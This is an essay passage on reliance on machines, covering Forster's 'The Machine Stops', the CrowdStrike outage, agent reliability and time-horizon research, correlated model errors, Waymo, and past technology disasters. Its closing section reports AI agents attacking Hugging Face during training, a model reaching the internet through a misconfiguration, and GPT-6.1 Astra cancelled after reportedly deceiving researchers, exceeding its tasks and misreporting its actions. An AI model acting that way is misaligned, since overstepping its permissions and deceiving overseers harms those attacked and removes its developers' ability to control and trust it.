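In the story, people live alone in underground cells, where the Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. They rarely meet and dislike touching one another. Officials kill babies who seem likely to grow strong, because strength has no use in a cell. Vashti, who lectures on music through the Machine, is quite happy with this life, but her son Kuno is not. He trains himself to walk longer distances, finds an old shaft and climbs to the surface, where he glimpses people living without the Machine before its repair equipment drags him back down.

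Then small things go wrong. The music has strange noises in it, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bathwater smells. People complain to a committee, which tells them that the repair equipment itself needs repair. They are annoyed for a while, then get used to each defect and forget that things were ever better. Nobody understands the whole Machine any longer, because each engineer knows only part of it. When it finally stops, the people underground die. Kuno, dying with them, takes comfort that the people on the surface will carry on.

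Forster combines this section's arguments in an order that Kaczynski did not consider. The Machine first works well enough for people to give up other ways of living, then works badly while they make excuses for it, and finally breaks down. None of this requires the Machine to want power. Its collapse does not free the people underground, who have lost the strength and knowledge to live without it, and the survivors are people who never depended on it.

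Real societies depend on many machines, owned by different people and understood by many more. Forster's catastrophe requires one machine that does everything, with no working copy and nobody outside who can help. A single fault on 19 July 2024 came close enough to these conditions to show which of them matter.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the innermost layer of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 Coordinated Universal Time that morning, the company sent out a file describing new kinds of suspicious activity. The file made Falcon look for 21 pieces of information, but the rest of the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike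 had a separate program to check such files, but that program also had a bug and let the file through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged disproportionately to airlines, banks, hospitals and other large organisations. Many family doctors in England could not open patients' records, hospitals in several countries postponed operations, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. This was another common-cause failure, because a spare computer was no help if it was also running Falcon.

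Most of these machines crashed again before they could download a corrected file, so somebody usually had to go to each one, start it in a restricted mode, delete the bad file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to type a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on computers that had also crashed. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or two to three working days for 100,000 people. CrowdStrike said on 25 July that more than 97% of its Windows customers' machines were running again.

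People also kept some services going without the computers. Airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand, and doctors went back to paper notes and prescriptions. This worked best for tasks in which one person could deal with one customer at a time. Delta Air Lines could not match crews to flights on paper, because it would have had to keep track of thousands of pilots and flight attendants who were in the wrong cities. Its scheduling software could not keep up with the number of changes even after the computers restarted, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

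### Whether a breakdown gives people power back

People regained control during the outage because many of them still knew how to repair computers, and most other computers were working and could be used to look up instructions. The breakdown briefly gave power mainly to the technicians who could fix the machines, and they used it to put the machines back in charge. It left passengers at the airports with fewer choices.

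How long people can manage without a machine depends on what they can still do by hand and how much they have stored. Suppose a city needs 100 lorryloads of food a day and keeps 200 in its warehouses. If the delivery software stops and dispatchers can still send out 60 new loads a day by telephone, the city draws 40 a day from its stock, which lasts five days. If they have lost the skill and can send only 20, the stock lasts two and a half days. If the repair takes three days, people go hungry only in the second case.

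Lanier's crash, which saves people from the robots, is less of a rescue than it sounds, because it has the same immediate effect as switching the machines off. If turning them off would amount to suicide, as Kaczynski put it, then a long enough breakdown would also kill people. People who could survive a long breakdown could also survive switching the machines off deliberately, so they would already have had much of the power to stop them. A short breakdown may still help, because people could learn from it what they can no longer do themselves.

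People can decide to relearn a skill they have handed over to machines. In 2015 the US Naval Academy began teaching its students to navigate by the stars again after years of relying on satellites, partly because an enemy might disable them. The academy could do this fairly easily because it still had access to the books, the instruments and some people who knew how to use them. Recovery gets harder with each generation that grows up without the skill, which is how the engineers in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" came to understand only their own parts of the Machine.

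## How reliable a machine must be to replace a person

An employer who is thinking of replacing a person with a machine rarely begins by asking how everyone would manage if the machine stopped. She compares costs. For each task, she adds the average cost of mistakes to the cost of getting the work done:

cost per task = running cost + error rate × loss per error.

She does the same calculation for a person and chooses whichever costs less. She may therefore choose a machine that makes more mistakes than a person, or reject one that makes fewer, as these invented figures illustrate.

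| Task | Who does it | Running cost | Error rate | Loss per error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a receipt | Person | £2.00 | 1% | £20 | £2.20 |
| Entering a receipt | Machine | £0.10 | 4% | £20 | £0.90 |
| Answering a question about a medicine | Person | £3.00 | 1% | £50 | £3.50 |
| Answering a question about a medicine | Machine | £0.10 | 0.5% | £1,000 | £5.10 |

The machine that enters receipts makes four times as many mistakes as the clerk and still costs less than half as much. The machine that answers questions about medicines makes half as many mistakes as the pharmacist, but each mistake costs 20 times as much, because the machine gives a fluent wrong answer and the customer acts on it when an unsure pharmacist would have looked at the label or asked a colleague. This machine would be cheaper than the pharmacist only if its mistakes cost less than £680 each.

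The cost calculation also depends on who pays for the machine's mistakes. The Post Office made subpostmasters cover the false shortfalls that Horizon reported, so Horizon looked much cheaper to the Post Office than it was.

An employer can also let the machine do the work and pay a person to check it. If checking an answer about a medicine costs £1 and catches 90% of the mistakes, the total falls to £1.60, less than either the pharmacist or the machine costs alone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, think this is why programmers took up AI coding assistants despite their faults. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. If the checker is careless and catches only 50% of the mistakes, the total rises to £3.60, slightly more than the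 pharmacist costs. Bainbridge's work on monitoring suggests that people become careless when mistakes are rare.

### How errors add up over a long task

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time. It usually falls as the task gets longer, because more steps can go wrong. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, a machine that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of the steps right.

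Catching errors helps as much as avoiding them. If a machine made a mistake on one step in 100 but noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 would spoil the task, and it would complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time. People get through long projects largely by catching and fixing their own mistakes.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) turned this reasoning into a simple model of AI agents. He used measurements by METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it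 may need only a few minutes for each.

Ord's assumption is that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human working time, however far it has got. Statisticians call this chance the *hazard rate*. Write S(t) for the probability of completing a task of length t. If the hazard rate is constant, it makes no difference whether someone thinks of three hours' work as one task or as a one-hour task followed by a two-hour task, so

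S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b).

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the agent completes a task of that length half the time, a task twice as long a quarter of the time, and in general

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, with T50 as the half-life. Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate p, which is T50 × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/690.

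Under this model, an agent that can try again after each failure needs 2^(t/T50) attempts on average to complete a task of length t, where T50 is its 50% horizon. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of the economics of AI agents, compares this rising cost with a person's, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose an agent costs £1 for each hour of human work it attempts, and a person costs £50 an hour. The agent remains cheaper until it needs 50 attempts, which happens at about 5.6 times its 50% horizon, where it succeeds only 2% of the time. A machine that nearly always fails could therefore be the cheaper choice, but only if somebody can recognise the one success at almost no cost, the failed attempts do no harm, and each attempt has an independent chance of succeeding.

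### Where the constant rate fails to fit

METR's 80% horizons are consistently shorter than Ord's model predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

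The error is small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for. The predicted horizon is more than three times too long for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least 1.7 times too long for Claude Mythos Preview, and more if Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon is above 16 hours. METR had already found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate implies they would be about three times shorter.

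Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted another researcher's analysis that used a more flexible curve,

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the agent is most likely to fail early and becomes safer the longer it survives. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with the same 50% horizon as a person would therefore do worse than the person on very long tasks and better on very short ones.

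However, success rates can fall off in this way even if the hazard rate is constant within each task. If an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half, its 50% horizon over all the tasks is about 2 hours 36 minutes and its 80% horizon about 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. The agent appears to become safer as it goes on because the long tasks it completes are mostly from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's, however precisely measured, cannot show that the hazard falls within a task.

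Running an agent on the same task several times provides better evidence. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in 83% of cases in METR's repeated runs, an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and success rates had depended only on task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is a little over two hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

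Zhao used the repeated runs to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that it falls, and for the five strongest models in METR's original data it seemed, if anything, to rise. These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In METR's newer data, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. Zhao also reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting. The analysis gives good reason to doubt Ord's revised view, but only weak reason to believe the opposite.

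If an agent always fails at certain tasks, retrying them wastes an employer's money, and the calculation that made a 2% success rate good enough no longer holds. But if she can recognise those tasks beforehand, she can give them to a person and leave the agent with work it does almost perfectly.

### What a time horizon leaves out

Many jobs need a success rate of 99% or more, and nobody knows the 99% horizon of any leading model. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's original model would put it at about four minutes, and METR's fitted curve, extended to 99%, would put it at about seven seconds. Ord notes that the flexible curve generally gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's type of curve does, and he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil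 the result.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each comes with clear instructions and usually a program that scores the result. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the problem, so an employee who knows the project might finish much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

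The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable times from people attempting 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time hardly changed, so METR's chart is a better guide to how fast agents are improving than to how long a task any of them can do. Equal steps on the chart may not mean equal progress. According to Nguyen and Fithian, tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which makes going from three minutes to 30 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

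By 2026 the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models reliably. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but its February progress report (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

In November, METR released new measurements that include longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential progress on some abilities and much weaker results on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered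 none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts mislead people about real work. He cites OpenAI's internal figures, which show that the 80% horizon on actual research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The two findings are consistent, since developers can train a model most easily on work that a computer can mark.

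### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 questions from GAIA, a general test that requires browsing the web and handling files. They also tested them on the 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that earlier checks had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

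Over two years, the models became far more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was harmlessly reworded, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Recent models were better at estimating how often they would be right, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. An employer who wants to check only the doubtful work needs them to do this. The most common breach of the airline's rules was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

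Some of the apparent stagnation may come from the scoring. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that fails all five times scores 1, the maximum, because it is perfectly consistent. A better model that succeeds three times out of five scores only 0.04. A model that is starting to solve hard tasks will therefore look less consistent for a while, even though an employer would prefer it. The study's findings on rewording and self-knowledge do not have this scoring problem, and they are more worrying for unattended use. The study covers only two kinds of work, with one agent setup for each.

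### How much testing shows that a machine is reliable

An employer can find a machine's common mistakes in a short trial, but ruling out rare ones takes many more tasks. The standard calculation is based on how long an unreliable machine could go without failing. If a machine fails once in every N tasks on average, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without failing is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3N. After 3N successes in a row, the employer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in N.

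To show that a machine gets at least 99% of invoices right, a tester needs to run it on about 300 invoices without a mistake. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000 invoices, which a large company may process in a day. Even a perfect score on all 228 tasks in METR's current set would show only that an agent fails less than about 1.3% of the time on similar tasks.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Engineering.com's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their starting figure as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving. The number of miles a fleet must drive without a death is then

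n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that proving some safety claims would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that companies could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

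The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as software reliability specialist Lorenzo Strigini points out on an engineering mailing list quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its software every few weeks is testing a new system each time. In practice most updates change little, and it would be silly to ignore all the miles driven before an update, but there is no formula for how many of them still count.

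Aviation's standard is even harder to prove. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and proving that a system meets it would take three billion hours without one. Engineers therefore also analyse and test each part separately, as they did with the Webb telescope, and add backups. Nobody can yet test the parts of a language model in this way.

### Waymo's record

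Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven enough miles to test some of this. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compares Waymo's crashes with benchmarks for human drivers that the researchers built from police reports and mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have caused and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

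These miles provide almost no evidence about deaths. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had about 0.6 fatal accidents over the same distance, with a 54% chance of having none. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rates. Waymo's own figures, reported by EVwire, cover more than 220 million miles through March 2026. The company reports 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. That implies about three crashes, compared with 48 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

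Waymo supplied much of this evidence itself, and comparing its cars with human drivers is hard because companies report minor bumps that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, therefore counted only crashes serious enough for a police report. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, and the institute also concluded that they crash less often than people do. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer on the roads where they operate is now strong. The company's figures up to March 2026 cover less than RAND's 275 million miles, but its cars should have passed that distance by the summer at the reported rate of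 more than four million miles a week.

Avoiding crashes is only part of a taxi driver's job. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of such junctions without trouble. But in uncertain cases, a car sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm its reading of the scene. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo later changed the software to account for regional power cuts.

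Stopping is sensible when one self-driving car can't tell how to proceed, but dozens of cars stopping on the same evening can block fire engines. Remote staff are an adequate backup only if the cars need help at different times. If 1,000 cars each need a minute's help every 200 minutes, about five need help at any moment, and ten staff can cope easily. If a power cut leaves 300 of the cars needing help at once, the last of them waits about half an hour.

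### Backups that fail together

Engineers add backups because two independent units will hardly ever fail at once. The European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket carried two guidance units on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, but they had the same hardware and ran the same software. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold anything above 32,767. The number was too big, and both units shut down, the backup a fraction of a second before the main one. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

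The software came from Ariane 4, whose different flight path never produced such a large number. The failed calculation was not needed after lift-off. The official inquiry found that the designers had prepared for random hardware faults. A spare unit is an excellent defence against those, but it could not help here because both units ran the same faulty program.

A backup program written by different people can still fail in the same cases as the original. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two American universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The versions were good, and six of them never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases,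 roughly ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes in the same parts.

The experiment weakens the case for having different companies build the missile shield, as the Eastport Study Group had proposed a year earlier. Separate teams avoid many shared errors, but the experiment shows that engineers cannot just multiply the failure rates to get the chance that all the programs fail together, even when the teams know exactly what the program has to do.

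Language models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 independent models were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

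The pattern also appears outside Colombian law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found substantial agreement among their mistakes, including between models with no publicly known connection. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. An employer who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will see fewer mistakes, but the second model may catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

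Faulty tests may explain some of this agreement. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and on one of those 160 they all chose the same answer. They may have shared a misconception, or the official answer may have been wrong and theirs right. Errors in the answer key can explain a few such cases, but probably not a rate of 87% across a whole test.

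People also share misconceptions, but a hundred clerks will rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. Consider a chain of 100 shops, each with a clerk who orders the stock and gets it badly wrong on 1% of days. On an average day one shop runs out, and its neighbours can help. If they can cover for up to five shops, the chain will have more empty shops than it can handle about once in five years. A program that ordered for every shop and went wrong on only one day in 200 would halve the average number of empty shops, but it would empty all 100 at once, nearly twice a year. An empty shop costs the chain little when its neighbours are stocked and a great deal when they are empty too. The program's lower error rate would therefore be enough to justify using it only if every error cost the same. Airlines had a similar problem when the CrowdStrike update crashed their main computers and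 their spares together.

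## Whether disasters stop a technology

A chain of 100 shops might well give ordering back to its clerks if its ordering program left every shop without stock on the same day. In Vernor Vinge's imagined future, whole industries react this way to failed software projects, and demand for better computers ends. Passenger airships disappeared after the Hindenburg fire. But jet airliners and steam boilers also had deadly public accidents, and both became more widespread afterwards.

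The difference might depend on whether investigators found the cause, whether engineers could fix it, whether customers had a substitute, who bore the loss, and who could order a halt. Whether the technology was already in decline also matters, because people tend to blame a decline on the most memorable event during it.

### Airships after the Hindenburg

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937. The fire killed 35 of the 97 people on board and one man on the ground. A second German airship, the Graf Zeppelin, was flying home from Brazil at the time, and after it landed, no airship carried paying passengers across an ocean again.

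American and German investigators thought that a spark had probably ignited leaking hydrogen, though they never established what caused the leak. Engineers already knew that using helium would prevent such fires whatever the cause of the leak, because helium does not burn. It also lifts an airship nearly as well as hydrogen. But almost all of the world's helium came from the United States, which restricted exports. Congress relaxed the restrictions after the fire, and the Zeppelin company prepared its next ship for helium. Then Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and Harold Ickes, the American interior secretary, blocked the sale because he feared military use. The new ship flew with hydrogen and never carried paying passengers. Hermann Göring had it scrapped in 1940, along with the Graf Zeppelin.

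Most countries had given up on large airships before the Hindenburg caught fire in May 1937. Britain abandoned them in 1931, after its R101 crashed in France and killed 48 people. The US Navy built no more large rigid airships after losing the Akron in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the Macon in 1935. Aeroplanes were also becoming competitive. Pan American Airways ordered six Boeing 314 flying boats in July 1936, ten months before the fire. In 1939 they began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in about half the time the Hindenburg had taken, for $375 each way, compared with $450 on the Hindenburg in 1937.

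The fire ended a German airship service that was not in decline. The Hindenburg's return flight was fully booked, and the Zeppelin company was building another ship. But passengers were about to get a faster and slightly cheaper way to cross the Atlantic, so the airships would probably not have lasted much longer even without the fire.

### The Comet and the jet airliner

Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in regular service, began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying the aircraft while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with fire and other suspected causes. It resumed flights on 23 March, before anyone had found the real cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. This time the British government withdrew the Comet's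 certificate of airworthiness within days.

Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as flying would. After the equivalent of 3,057 flights, the metal tore open from a crack near the corner of a window. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for this kind of failure before the crashes, and it had lasted about 18,000 cycles, roughly six times as long. But the company had earlier subjected the same section to twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal around the windows and accidentally made it more resistant to cracking.

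Airlines went back to propeller aircraft as a substitute for a few years, but they did not give up on jets. In October 1955 Pan American ordered 45 jets from Boeing and Douglas, which could use the published British findings. A redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before Pan American's first Boeing 707 service. De Havilland built just over 110 Comets of all types, while Boeing built more than 800 707s. Much of the commercial loss therefore fell on de Havilland, which had built the first jet airliner, and its competitors learned from its mistake.

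### Steam boilers

Nobody could have halted the use of steam boilers. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that about 230 steamboat explosions killed more than 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848. Passengers kept buying tickets because the main alternative along many western rivers was a much slower journey by road.

Finding the causes of boiler explosions took longer than it did for the Comet, since the explosions destroyed most of the evidence. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia deliberately burst boilers in experiments partly funded by the federal government. The experimenters rejected some popular theories, such as the idea that water in an overheated boiler turned into an explosive gas, and blamed more ordinary faults such as excessive pressure, bad metal and low water. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required pressure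 tests and licensed engineers.

The worst explosion happened despite the stronger law. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi, killing well over 1,000 people, most of them Union soldiers returning home from prison camps. A mechanic had hastily patched a leaking boiler a few days earlier, and the boat was carrying several times as many people as the law allowed.

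The law did not cover factories either. Some owners bought insurance from companies that inspected boilers first, since these companies would have to pay for an explosion. In 1905 a boiler exploded and destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Two years later the state passed a law that led to detailed rules for building boilers, and in 1915 American mechanical engineers completed a model code for the whole country.

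Steam power in American factories grew from about 1.2 million horsepower in 1870 to more than 8 million in 1900. Boiler explosions led to better boilers, but this took most of a century, during which people came to use far more of the dangerous ones.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States were already falling before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, though many people date the industry's decline to that accident.

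| Year | Reactors ordered in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1973 | More than 40 |
| 1974 | 28 |
| 1975 | 4 |
| 1976 | 3 |
| 1977 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 |

Orders had fallen by about 95% before the accident, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 onwards. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After oil prices rose in 1973, growth slowed to roughly 3%, at which doubling takes 23 years. The inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt of capacity had also more than doubled between reactors begun in the late 1960s and those begun a few years later.

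The accident still hurt the nuclear industry. Nobody died in it, and investigators soon understood what had happened, but regulators demanded expensive changes to reactors still under construction and began to require evacuation plans for the surrounding area. On Long Island, the county government refused to take part in a plan for the new Shoreham plant. Its owner finished the reactor at a cost of about $6 billion but never sold electricity from it. Elsewhere, utilities completed dozens of reactors they had already begun, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% in 1979 to about 19% in 1990. Whether the industry appears to have collapsed or grown therefore depends on whether one counts new orders or the electricity it produced.

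The worldwide pattern was similar. Builders started work on more than 40 reactors in 1976, about 20 in 1985, the year before Chernobyl, and only a few a year by the early 1990s. How a country reacted depended heavily on what other sources of electricity it had. Italy had few reactors and closed them all by 1990, after a referendum. France, which got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, continued its nuclear program. Ukraine, where the disaster had happened, banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban three years later when it was short of electricity.

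The Chernobyl plant had three other reactors. Engineers modified the control rods and fuel to make another explosion much less likely, and the last of the three ran until December 2000, more than fourteen years after the disaster.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and with each change it lost its record of where she had been heading. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

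Uber stopped its tests, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The company returned to public roads in Pittsburgh nine months later and sold its self-driving business in December 2020. But the same month Uber resumed testing, Waymo launched a paid taxi service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe.

Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misidentified the collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later. The regulator objected to the car's behaviour and said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise had shown officials a video of the accident without pointing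 out the dragging.

Cruise fixed the software within weeks by making its cars stay still after such a collision, but this did not save the company. Its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The accident was probably not the only reason Cruise closed. Two months earlier, one of its taxis had collided with a fire engine, and California had asked it to halve its fleet. Cruise was also losing a lot of money. But Waymo, which was also expensive and worked on the same streets, continued to grow. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also began offering rides in 2025. Californian officials had decided that they could not trust Cruise, but they did not apply that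 judgement to the other companies.

### Why some technologies survived

| Technology | Was the cause found? | Could it be fixed? | Substitute | Who bore the loss? | Who could order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airships | Probably | Yes, with American helium | Ocean liners, soon aeroplanes | Passengers, crew and the Zeppelin company | The German government |
| Jet airliners | Yes | Yes | Propeller aircraft, which were slower | Passengers, crew and de Havilland | The British government |
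| Steam boilers | Eventually | Yes, gradually | Few at first | Passengers and workers, later insurers too | At first nobody |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Mostly, at high cost | Coal, oil and gas | Nearby residents, owners and customers | Regulators, governments and sometimes voters |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Yes | Human drivers | Pedestrians and the companies' owners | State officials |

The number of deaths is a poor predictor of whether a technology survives a disaster. Boilers killed far more people than airships, but they stayed in use because factory owners needed steam, whereas travellers could do without airships like the Hindenburg. When engineers could fix the fault and customers still wanted the product, the disaster mostly moved business to another company, as happened with jets and driverless taxis.

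These five famous cases count against the idea that one spectacular failure is usually enough to stop a useful technology. In the two cases where the technology declined, it already had other problems before the accident. Five cases cannot prove a rule, though, and a technology that failed early enough may never have become famous.

### The pauses of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it earns. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks while engineers improved the isolation and monitoring of the training systems. OpenAI delayed some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that a new system for catching suspicious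 behaviour within 30 minutes would need 20% more computing power, an expense that will continue after the pause.

In September another research model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI also abandoned a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came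 out on 17 November, less than two months later.

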